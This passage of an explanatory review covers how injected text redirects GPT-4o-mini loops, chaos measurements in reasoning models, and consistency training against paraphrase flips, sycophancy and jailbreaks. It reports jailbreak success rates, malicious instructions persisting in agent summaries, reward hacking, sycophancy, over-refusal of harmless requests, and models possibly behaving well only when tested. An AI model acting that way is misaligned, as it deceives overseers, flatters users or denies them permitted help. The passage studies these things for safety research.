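Suppose a run is in group A before the injection and group B just after it. If it ends in A, it counts as a return. If it ends in B, it counts as both a lasting departure and a stay in the new group. If it ends in C, it counts only as a lasting departure. Whether a run counts as a raw switch depends on its twin, so a run that moves from A to B doesn't count if its twin also drifted to B.

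### Results with limited memory

The table shows the results for five of the eight doses, with 200 runs at each.

| Tokens injected | Raw switching | Net switching | Staying in the new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

The raw switching rate reached 50% at about 40 tokens, roughly two sentences, and leveled off near 67%. But two undisturbed runs from the same opening ended in different groups 34.7% of the time, so chance could account for more than two-thirds of the switching at 40 tokens. The effect net of this baseline never exceeded 32 percentage points.

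The 40-token figure is also imprecise. Three estimation methods gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens, and the 95% interval is wide, from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the study used only five kinds of opening text. These kinds may respond very differently. In a smaller test with ten runs of each kind, 400 tokens switched eight of the practical runs and one of the emotional ones.

Most disturbed runs did not visibly change group when the text was injected. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs (34.5%) did. Of these, 32 stayed in the new group, 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended in a third, so 56 runs (28%) left their original group for good. Kaplanski reports that about 36% left for good, which cannot come from the same counts because it exceeds the share of runs that changed group at the injection. He may have used a different grouping for that figure.

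Only 19% of the runs that jumped returned to their original group. This low rate may not count against an attractor, because undisturbed runs change groups too, and Kaplanski subtracts the floor only from raw switching. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often an undisturbed run is still in its step-14 group at step 29.

The content of the injection also mattered. In a pilot with 50 runs per condition, raw switching was 54% after text from another run, 24% after an off-topic paragraph and 18% after a string of random English words. Text that does not fit therefore seems less likely to push the loop off course. However, the last two figures are below the 35% floor, and an irrelevant paragraph is unlikely to make two runs agree more often than chance. The floor was probably lower in the pilot, so the 35% may not apply to Kaplanski's other experiments.

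### Results with the full history

Kaplanski repeated the experiment without cutting the transcript, and added doses of up to 3,000 tokens.

| Tokens injected | Changed group at the injection | Lasting departure | Staying in the new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
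| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The rate of lasting departure passes 50% with injections of about 400 tokens and levels off at 75% to 80% from 1,500 tokens. The first column is not very informative for the largest injections. A thousand tokens is about 4,000 characters, which fills the whole stretch of text that the embedding covers, so the measured text is bound to change when the injection arrives. The final group is a fairer measure because, by the last step, that stretch contains only the model's own later output.

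The share of runs that stayed in the new group fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, but Kaplanski concludes that this dip came largely from when and how he measured the groups. To test whether very large injections push a loop through one basin and into another, he continued the runs for 50 more steps. With the groups unchanged, the share was then 53% at 1,500 tokens and 46% at 2,000, so most of the dip had disappeared. The longer runs also show that the departures last, since 64 steps after the injection, about half of the runs at each of the three highest doses were in the group they had jumped to.

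He made the larger injections by joining passages from several runs. When he instead repeated a single passage to the same length, the rate of lasting departure fell to between 54% and 58%. A loop may recover more easily from one repeated passage than from a mixture, though this test had only 50 runs at each dose.

### When the injection replaces the whole text

In two other loops, each output replaced the previous text. One paraphrased the text, and the other summarised and negated it. At first, almost any injection seemed to redirect them. Even random words made both loops switch 100% of the time.

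The design guarantees most of this result. Each output becomes the entire next input, and Kaplanski replaced the output of step 15 with the injected text. The input at step 16 therefore contained none of the old text for the loop to return to. A model that paraphrases well should then keep the new subject indefinitely, so the switch shows that the model followed its instruction.

To separate the model's response from this effect, he let the model see the injected text for only one step. The program then removed that text but kept the model's output from that step. The table compares raw switching under the two methods, with 50 runs per cell.

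| Loop | Tokens injected | Injected text kept | Model sees the text once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, transcript kept | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue, transcript kept | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, text replaced | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, text replaced | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, text replaced | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, text replaced | 200 | 92% | 12% |

In the two loops that replace their text, switching falls by 60 to 80 percentage points when the injection does not become the next input. The 12% to 32% switching that remains may be chance, particularly since larger injections caused less switching. Kaplanski lists 0% switching for undisturbed runs in these tests, but he lists the same figure for the transcript loop, where two undisturbed runs disagreed 35% of the time in the main experiment. The 0% therefore cannot be a stochastic floor, and a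 separate floor has to be measured for the two loops that replace their text.

The same problem can occur in software agents that periodically replace their history with a summary. If a malicious instruction gets into the summary, the agent no longer has the earlier text that might have counteracted it.

### No attractor, or text that stays in memory?

If a loop doesn't return to its earlier behavior after a disturbance, it may have no attractor, or the disturbance may still be acting on it. In the numerical examples, a disturbance changes the state once, and the rule then acts on the changed state. When a loop keeps its full transcript, the injected text stays in the model's input at every later step. The full transcript can therefore never return to its earlier state, and only its most recent part can come to resemble what the loop was writing before the disturbance.

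Kaplanski argues that lasting departure is rarer in the loop with limited memory because the program cuts out the injected text within 10 to 15 steps, after which the loop drifts back to its usual behaviour. His own figures make this doubtful for the doses he tested. He says an output is about 600 characters long, so the 14 outputs after the injection total about 8,400 characters. An injection of 400 tokens adds about 1,600, bringing the total to 10,000, which is within the limit of 12,000. Unless the outputs were much longer than he says, the injected text was still in memory at the end. The program cuts the oldest text first, so it would have removed most of what the loop wrote before the injection, which should make a return harder.

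The jump rates raise a second doubt. At step 15, the transcript had about 10,000 characters, so a 400-token injection did not yet reach the limit. Both loops should therefore have changed group equally often at that step, but they did not.

| At 400 tokens | Limited memory | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Changed group at the injection | 34.5% | 68% |
| Share of those that ended outside the original group | 81% | 78% |
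| Share of those that ended in the new group | 46% | 43% |

Among the runs that jumped, the outcomes were almost the same with either kind of memory. The difference in how many runs departed for good comes almost entirely from how many jumped, which the memory limit could hardly have affected. The clustering is a more likely cause, if he drew the groups separately for each experiment. When he applied another method, HDBSCAN, to the limited-memory runs, 68.5% changed group at the injection, and 39.5% of all runs stayed in the new group, compared with 16% under the original method. The much higher rates above 400 tokens do not show whether memory made a difference, because he did not test those doses with limited memory.

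The single-step test is better evidence that memory matters. When the program removed the injected text from the transcript loop after one step, switching fell from 70% to 36% at 200 tokens. That is close to the 35% floor in the main experiment, although the floor in this smaller test may have been lower. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model continuing to read the injected text, so the low rate of return does not rule out an attractor.

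A clearer test would save the transcript at step 15 and continue many copies of it, some with an injection and some without. After a few steps, the program would delete the injected text from the disturbed copies and let all the copies continue. If the disturbed copies then returned to the group where the undisturbed ones remained, that would be good evidence of an attractor. If they continued in the new style, the loop would be following its most recent text.

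### Looking for a threshold

The switching rate in Kaplanski's curves rises gradually with dose, which suggests that the runs don't all leave their basins at the same dose. Each run could still have its own threshold, for example 30 tokens for some and 300 for others. But the curves would also rise gradually if there were no thresholds and longer injections had more influence on the later text. Giving several doses to copies of the same saved transcript would distinguish these explanations.

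If a loop settles more firmly as it runs, later injections should move it less. In the transcript loop, injecting 200 tokens caused 60% switching at step 5, 54% at step 15 and 62% at step 25. The last figure may be too high, because only four steps remained and the embedding still included the injected text. In a conversation between a curious user and a helpful assistant, both played by GPT-4o-mini, later injections did have less effect. Eighty tokens of off-topic text caused 78% switching at step 15 and 52% at step 25.

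All these results depend on what counts as a basin. When Kaplanski applied HDBSCAN to undisturbed runs of the transcript loop, it found only one or two large groups where K-means had produced 12. A "switch" between two of the 12 could therefore be a move within a single basin. The results also depend on which text is embedded. When he embedded only the latest output instead of the last 4,000 characters, the share that stayed in the new group at 400 tokens with limited memory rose from 16% to 27%.

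The experiments come from one author's preprint, and the main measurements cover only GPT-4o-mini. He also ran GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, and found the same broad differences between loops. Text from another run caused 38% switching in GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 54% in GPT-4o-mini. He did not repeat the main dose measurements, the floor or the test of lasting departure on GPT-4.1-nano.

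### Clusters without a disturbance

Someone tried to map DeepSeek V3's attractors from ordinary conversations in an informal experiment. He gave the model each of the 1,000 longest conversations in a public collection and asked which part felt "most alive", then embedded the answers and looked for clusters. Four methods of choosing the number of clusters all gave five. A classifier could predict an answer's cluster from an embedding of the conversation with moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.5).

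The experimenter describes attractors as stable patterns that resist disturbance up to a point, but he did not disturb anything. Each conversation led to a single answer, so the model had no loop to settle into, leave or return to. The clusters may just reflect what the conversations were about. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster consisted of sensual answers. A reader suggested asking a plainer question, such as one about the model's current processing, to see whether the same clusters appeared. Even if they did, testing whether the model returns to a pattern would require sending an unrelated message after the first answer, continuing for several turns, and then asking the question again.

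### Lyapunov exponents and claims of chaos

Some researchers measure stability by how fast two nearly identical runs separate. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate of that separation:

d(t) ≈ d(0)e^(λt)

Here d(0) is the distance between the runs at the start and d(t) the distance after t steps. If the distance doubles at every step, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A distance of 0.001 then grows to 0.002, then 0.004, and passes 1 after ten steps. If the distance halves at every step, as under the rule x/2 + 1, λ is about −0.69 and the runs converge.

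A positive exponent alone does not make a system chaotic. The rule 2x − 2 also doubles every gap, but its values grow without limit. In a chaotic system, nearby runs separate but stay within a limited range and never settle into a cycle. A standard example doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, while starting from 0.301 gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816. After seven steps the two runs are at 0.4 and 0.528, and neither can leave the range from 0 to 1.

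Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They made random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, too small to correspond to any change in wording. They then compared the runs by the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the model's last-layer activations, over a sliding window of 16 tokens, and between embeddings of the sentences it wrote.

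The model ran at temperature zero, so random sampling did not cause the runs to differ. Rounding is harder to rule out because the changes were 0.00025 to 0.0005 in size, and the 16-bit format can only represent typical activations in steps of about 0.0005. Repeating the unchanged prompt under the same conditions would show whether the arithmetic alone can make two runs differ, as it can on a busy server.

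In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical text, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the distance jumped, unlike the steady growth in the formula. Jaca and colleagues report that exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly and that they could not reliably estimate an overall exponent. They instead measured how many tokens the model wrote before the two texts first differed.

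They conclude that language models show signs of chaos and operate "near the edge of chaos", where λ is close to zero. Without a reliable value of λ, it is hard to say how near the edge a model is. The bounded distances are also weak evidence, because cosine distance can never exceed 2. If its arithmetic is repeatable, a model that has a limited context and always picks the most likely token must eventually repeat itself, so it cannot be chaotic in the strict sense. It could still behave much like a chaotic system for as long as anyone is likely to run it.

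Memory again affected the outcome when Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. The runs separated almost at once with very short windows of more than one token, and later with long windows. With windows of intermediate length, they never separated during the test. Both runs wrote the same text until it filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt, which left the model with identical input in both. This removed the disturbance completely, without anything pulling the run back.

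In the experiment, a disturbance changes the text only if it is large enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. This is a kind of threshold, but it applies to one choice of token rather than marking the edge of a basin of attraction, and the next near-tie has its own threshold.

Two runs can separate without leaving an attractor. Two weather forecasts that start from slightly different measurements can disagree completely after a few weeks, yet both still describe plausible weather for the place and season. Chaotic systems can have attractors like this, which keep a process within a region without fixing its path. To test for one in text, researchers would have to check whether the separated runs kept returning to the same range of subjects and styles, and whether they returned after a disturbance large enough to push them outside it.

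## Training and sampling methods that make answers more consistent

Developers can make a model's answers agree more often by training it on several versions of the same request, or by leaving the model unchanged and combining its answers to those versions when someone uses it. Both methods start by generating an answer to each version and comparing the results. Training then rewards the model when its answers agree, or teaches it to imitate the most common answer.

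### Why agreement needs a correctness term

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question under two wordings, and its probabilities for the two answers are p₁ under the first wording and p₂ under the second. A simple loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

loss = D(p₁, p₂) + λ(−ln p₁(y) − ln p₂(y))

D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, y is the correct answer, and λ is the weight given to correctness. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses this loss, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over both directions. The table shows both terms for three cases, with λ = 1.

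| Probability of "Yes" under each wording | Correct answer | Agreement term | Correctness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | Yes | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 99% and 99% | Yes | 0 | 0.02 |
| 99% and 99% | No | 0 | 9.21 |

Training a model to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question also requires a correctness term, because a model that answers "Yes" to every question is perfectly consistent. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model, on agreement alone, it answered "Yes" to every question about a set of X-rays, and its accuracy fell to chance. With both terms, the number of questions on which a paraphrase flipped the answer fell from 23 of 158 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%). Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe the evaluation pairs as ones on which the model was close to undecided, so 14.6% is probably higher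 than the rate in ordinary use.

Reasoning models can also collapse onto a single answer when training rewards each answer for matching the majority of the model's own samples. If a model gives answer A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, A usually wins the vote, so training makes A more likely whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 under such a reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because every sample agreed.

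*Co-rewarding* (2025) offers a partial remedy by training on rephrased questions as well as the originals. Its voting accuracy stayed stable, while that of plain majority voting fell sharply. But the reward still comes from the model itself, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement doesn't independently guarantee correctness.

### Flip-Flop Consistency

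Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, train a model on its own majority answers without using an answer key. They use classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and put each question into 4 to 15 prompt templates. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question under every template.
2. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the target. Otherwise the program skips the question.
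3. Training raises the probability of the target under every template.
4. The program picks the templates under which the model chose the target most confidently. Training pulls the probabilities under the other templates towards the average of this confident group, and also draws the group's members closer together.

For example, if seven of ten templates produce "true", then "true" becomes the target for all ten. When every template already confidently produces the same answer, the program treats them all as the confident group.

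The table gives averages over 11 datasets for Qwen2.5-3B, calculated from the paper's results. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. F1 measures correctness, counting both missed and wrongly assigned labels, and its spread is the standard deviation across templates. Swarm distillation is an older method that pulls all the templates towards their average, whichever answer each one leads to.

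| Training | Agreement | F1 | Spread of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Majority target only (steps 1 to 3) | 78.5% | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Full method | 78.5% | 56.5 | 6.7 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the majority target. The fourth step raises F1 by about half a point and does not improve agreement. Llama-3.2-3B improved by similar amounts with the full method, gaining 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1.

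The method depends on the majority answer usually being right. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen had 85% agreement but an F1 of 11.5 before training. Training raised agreement to 87% and lowered F1 to 10.0. It also raised agreement and slightly lowered F1 on WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to.

To test unseen wordings, Hejabi and colleagues trained on the first five templates of four datasets and evaluated on five other templates. Agreement and F1 improved on the new templates too, and training on more templates usually helped further. However, the largest set of training templates included the evaluation templates, so its results don't test unseen wordings. They also trained on one dataset and evaluated on another. F1 rose in 74 of 80 pairs and agreement in 64, although they had excluded the three datasets with the weakest results as sources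 of training data.

Hejabi and colleagues used only ordinary rewordings as templates, so their study does not cover typing errors or attacks. They also chose each answer by log-likelihood. That scoring method greatly exaggerated the effect of wording in the template study by Hua and colleagues, so some of the disagreement that training removed may have come from the scoring.

### RoParQ

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) trains models to check their own answers against a paraphrase. Choi took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrase them. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original questions and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question if Llama was right under all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings. This left about 10,300 questions, 70% of them for training.

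In the training examples, the model restates the question in its own words, writes a paraphrase and confirms that its answer stays the same. Choi's consistency score, XParaCon, is −log₂ of the average standard deviation in accuracy across the three wordings. The table shows this standard deviation in percentage points, converted back from XParaCon, so lower numbers mean more consistent answers.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
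|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Consistency and accuracy both improved in four of the six cases. The two exceptions were in mathematics, where Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, and Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Choi does not report results for models trained on the same questions without the paraphrase check, so it is unclear how much the check contributes.

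### Training against sycophancy and jailbreaks

Researchers at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to social pressure and attacks. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, pair a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which contains the same request plus text that should not affect the answer. For sycophancy, the extra text is a user's preference for a wrong option. For jailbreaks, it is text meant to get past a refusal. They compare two methods:

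- **Training on outputs.** The model answers the clean prompt, and training makes it give that answer to the wrapped prompt. James Chua and colleagues introduced this method, called bias-augmented consistency training.
- **Training on activations.** Training makes the model's internal values on the wrapped prompt resemble the original model's values on the clean one. It reduces the average squared distance between them, over every layer and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

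In a preliminary test, researchers copied the clean prompt's activations into a small Gemma model as it processed the wrapped prompt. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%.

The next table shows the results of training separate models against sycophancy (the first two rows) and jailbreaks (the other four). The harmless requests look harmful, so models refuse them more often than ordinary requests.

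| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash: original | Outputs | Activations | Gemma 3 27B: original | Outputs | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy avoided | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Successful attacks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Successful attacks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% | 55.5% | 18.4% | 38.7% |
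| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100% |

Training on outputs and training on activations reduced sycophancy by about the same amount in Gemma. In Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with, training on outputs helped a little and training on activations made no clear difference.

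Training on outputs stopped far more jailbreaks, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Irpan and colleagues report that milder settings caused fewer refusals but gave less protection. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but did not test this. The harmless sets are small (86 and 105 prompts), so differences of a few percentage points are unreliable. The attacks were fixed prompts, so the results do not show how well the trained models would resist an attacker who adapts.

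Training on outputs uses the current model's own answers, which avoids teaching it an older model's mistakes. Training Gemini against sycophancy on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead lowered its MMLU accuracy to 66.4%. The advantage was less clear for jailbreaks. Training on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, stopped fewer attacks than training on the model's own answers, but the model still answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

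### Voting, rewriting and lower temperature

Users who can't retrain a model can run it several times and take the most common answer. If three independent runs each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the chance that at least two are right is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

Majority voting also makes the result more repeatable. If each run is independently right 80% of the time, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, while two three-run votes disagree 18.6% of the time. If the errors are fully correlated, the three runs are always right or wrong together, so the vote is still correct only 80% of the time. If each independent run is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes the answer slightly more consistent but less accurate.

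Sampling several answers and taking the most common one can give the right answer even when fewer than half of the samples are right, provided the wrong answers are scattered across many alternatives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this to explain an early success on GSM8K, where taking the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) disputes the guide's claim that accuracy always improves with more samples. On most of the hard science problems it tested with small models, a vote of 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample, because the model's most likely answer was wrong. Neither agreement between the samples nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens identified these cases well enough to prevent the loss of accuracy.

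Voting over answers to reworded prompts can correct errors that rerunning the same prompt can't. If a model always misreads one wording, rerunning it produces the same mistake, but the answers to other wordings may outvote it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested a related method, averaging scores over paraphrases, on models that score recorded actions against a written instruction. Averaging reduced errors and contradictory scores in every model, but noticeable contradictions remained, and each paraphrase required a separate query. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores avoided the extra queries and made the scores more accurate.

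Another option is to rewrite every request into a standard form before the model answers. Hejabi and colleagues describe earlier work in which a small model learned to rewrite questions into wordings that the main model handled better, which improved accuracy in mathematics and everyday reasoning. To make answers consistent, the rewriting has to turn different wordings into the same text, or at least into texts that the model answers the same way, and it has to preserve the facts. In Zhu and colleagues' study of typing errors, rewriting the prompt first made a model less accurate because the rewriting changed some of the facts.

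Lowering the temperature makes reruns of one prompt more alike, but it does not make the model treat two wordings in the same way.

### The case for optimising consistency

In their August 2026 position paper, Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency directly. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when answers are compared. For example, a sycophantic model may praise an essay for one user and criticize the same essay for another, and each reply may look reasonable on its own.

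A consistency rule can be defined by a relation R between inputs and a relation S between outputs. The score φ is 0 if S holds whenever R does, and −1 otherwise. For paraphrases, R is "these prompts mean the same" and S is "these answers mean the same". For facts, R can be "these statements contradict each other", in which case the model should not call both true. Developers can add φ to the usual training objective with a weight, much as the loss above combines agreement with correctness.

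Pres and colleagues think such rules are practical because judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a correct one, and another model can do the judging. The rules can also cover a model's descriptions of itself. If a model's stated chance of answering a question correctly is 70%, it should succeed in about 70% of repeated attempts, although checking this requires an answer key. A model that explained its behaviour consistently would be easier to audit. They consider this worth some loss of accuracy, but do not argue that models should be perfectly consistent.

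### Entrenched errors and other objections

The most direct evidence that consistency training can entrench bad behaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to open models they had trained to misbehave. The table shows the average change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, for the two methods that Google DeepMind compared.

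| Behaviour before consistency training | Outputs | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad examples | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because agreeing with the user is a stable habit, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. They attribute the conflict with DeepMind's results to differences in the starting models. Their sycophantic models often gave bad answers even to clean prompts, so training on those answers reproduced the fault. Irpan and colleagues had kept only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the clean request. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by correcting sycophancy first and filtering the training data. When Africa and Mani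 tested the methods that generate new training answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base models but hardly changed in versions already trained with human feedback.

Training a model to ignore some differences between prompts could also make it ignore differences that matter. Gemini's refusals of harmless requests may be an example, if the model learned to react to the style of a jailbreak instead of the request inside it. Pres and colleagues' framework allows for rules that require answers to change, so developers could also train on pairs such as a question about ibuprofen asked with and without a mention of kidney disease. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet know when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes it too rigid.

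A third drawback is that consistency training may make answers less varied. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini's refusals were more uniform after training on outputs, while training on activations left more explanation and variation. They base this on reading examples, not on a measurement. For creative tasks, developers could train for consistent facts but let the wording vary, or leave those tasks out of the training.

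Pres and colleagues also say that strong consistency training could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognise when someone is testing it and behave better only then. They argue that a model that reliably describes its own behaviour should be easier to oversee, but that developers would still have to test for deception.

Many evaluations resemble the training too closely to show general consistency. The same two models wrote Choi's training and test paraphrases, and Irpan and colleagues combine results for jailbreak types seen in training with results for new ones. A 2024 study by Tianyi Yan and colleagues, as described by Hejabi and colleagues, provides some evidence of wider effects. It trained a model on paraphrased instructions and tested it on other changes, including typing errors and random text. The model's accuracy was on average 2.5% higher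 than that of a model with ordinary instruction training. Pres and colleagues hope that training on many consistency rules will carry over to new ones, as instruction training carries over to new instructions, but they report no experiment testing this.
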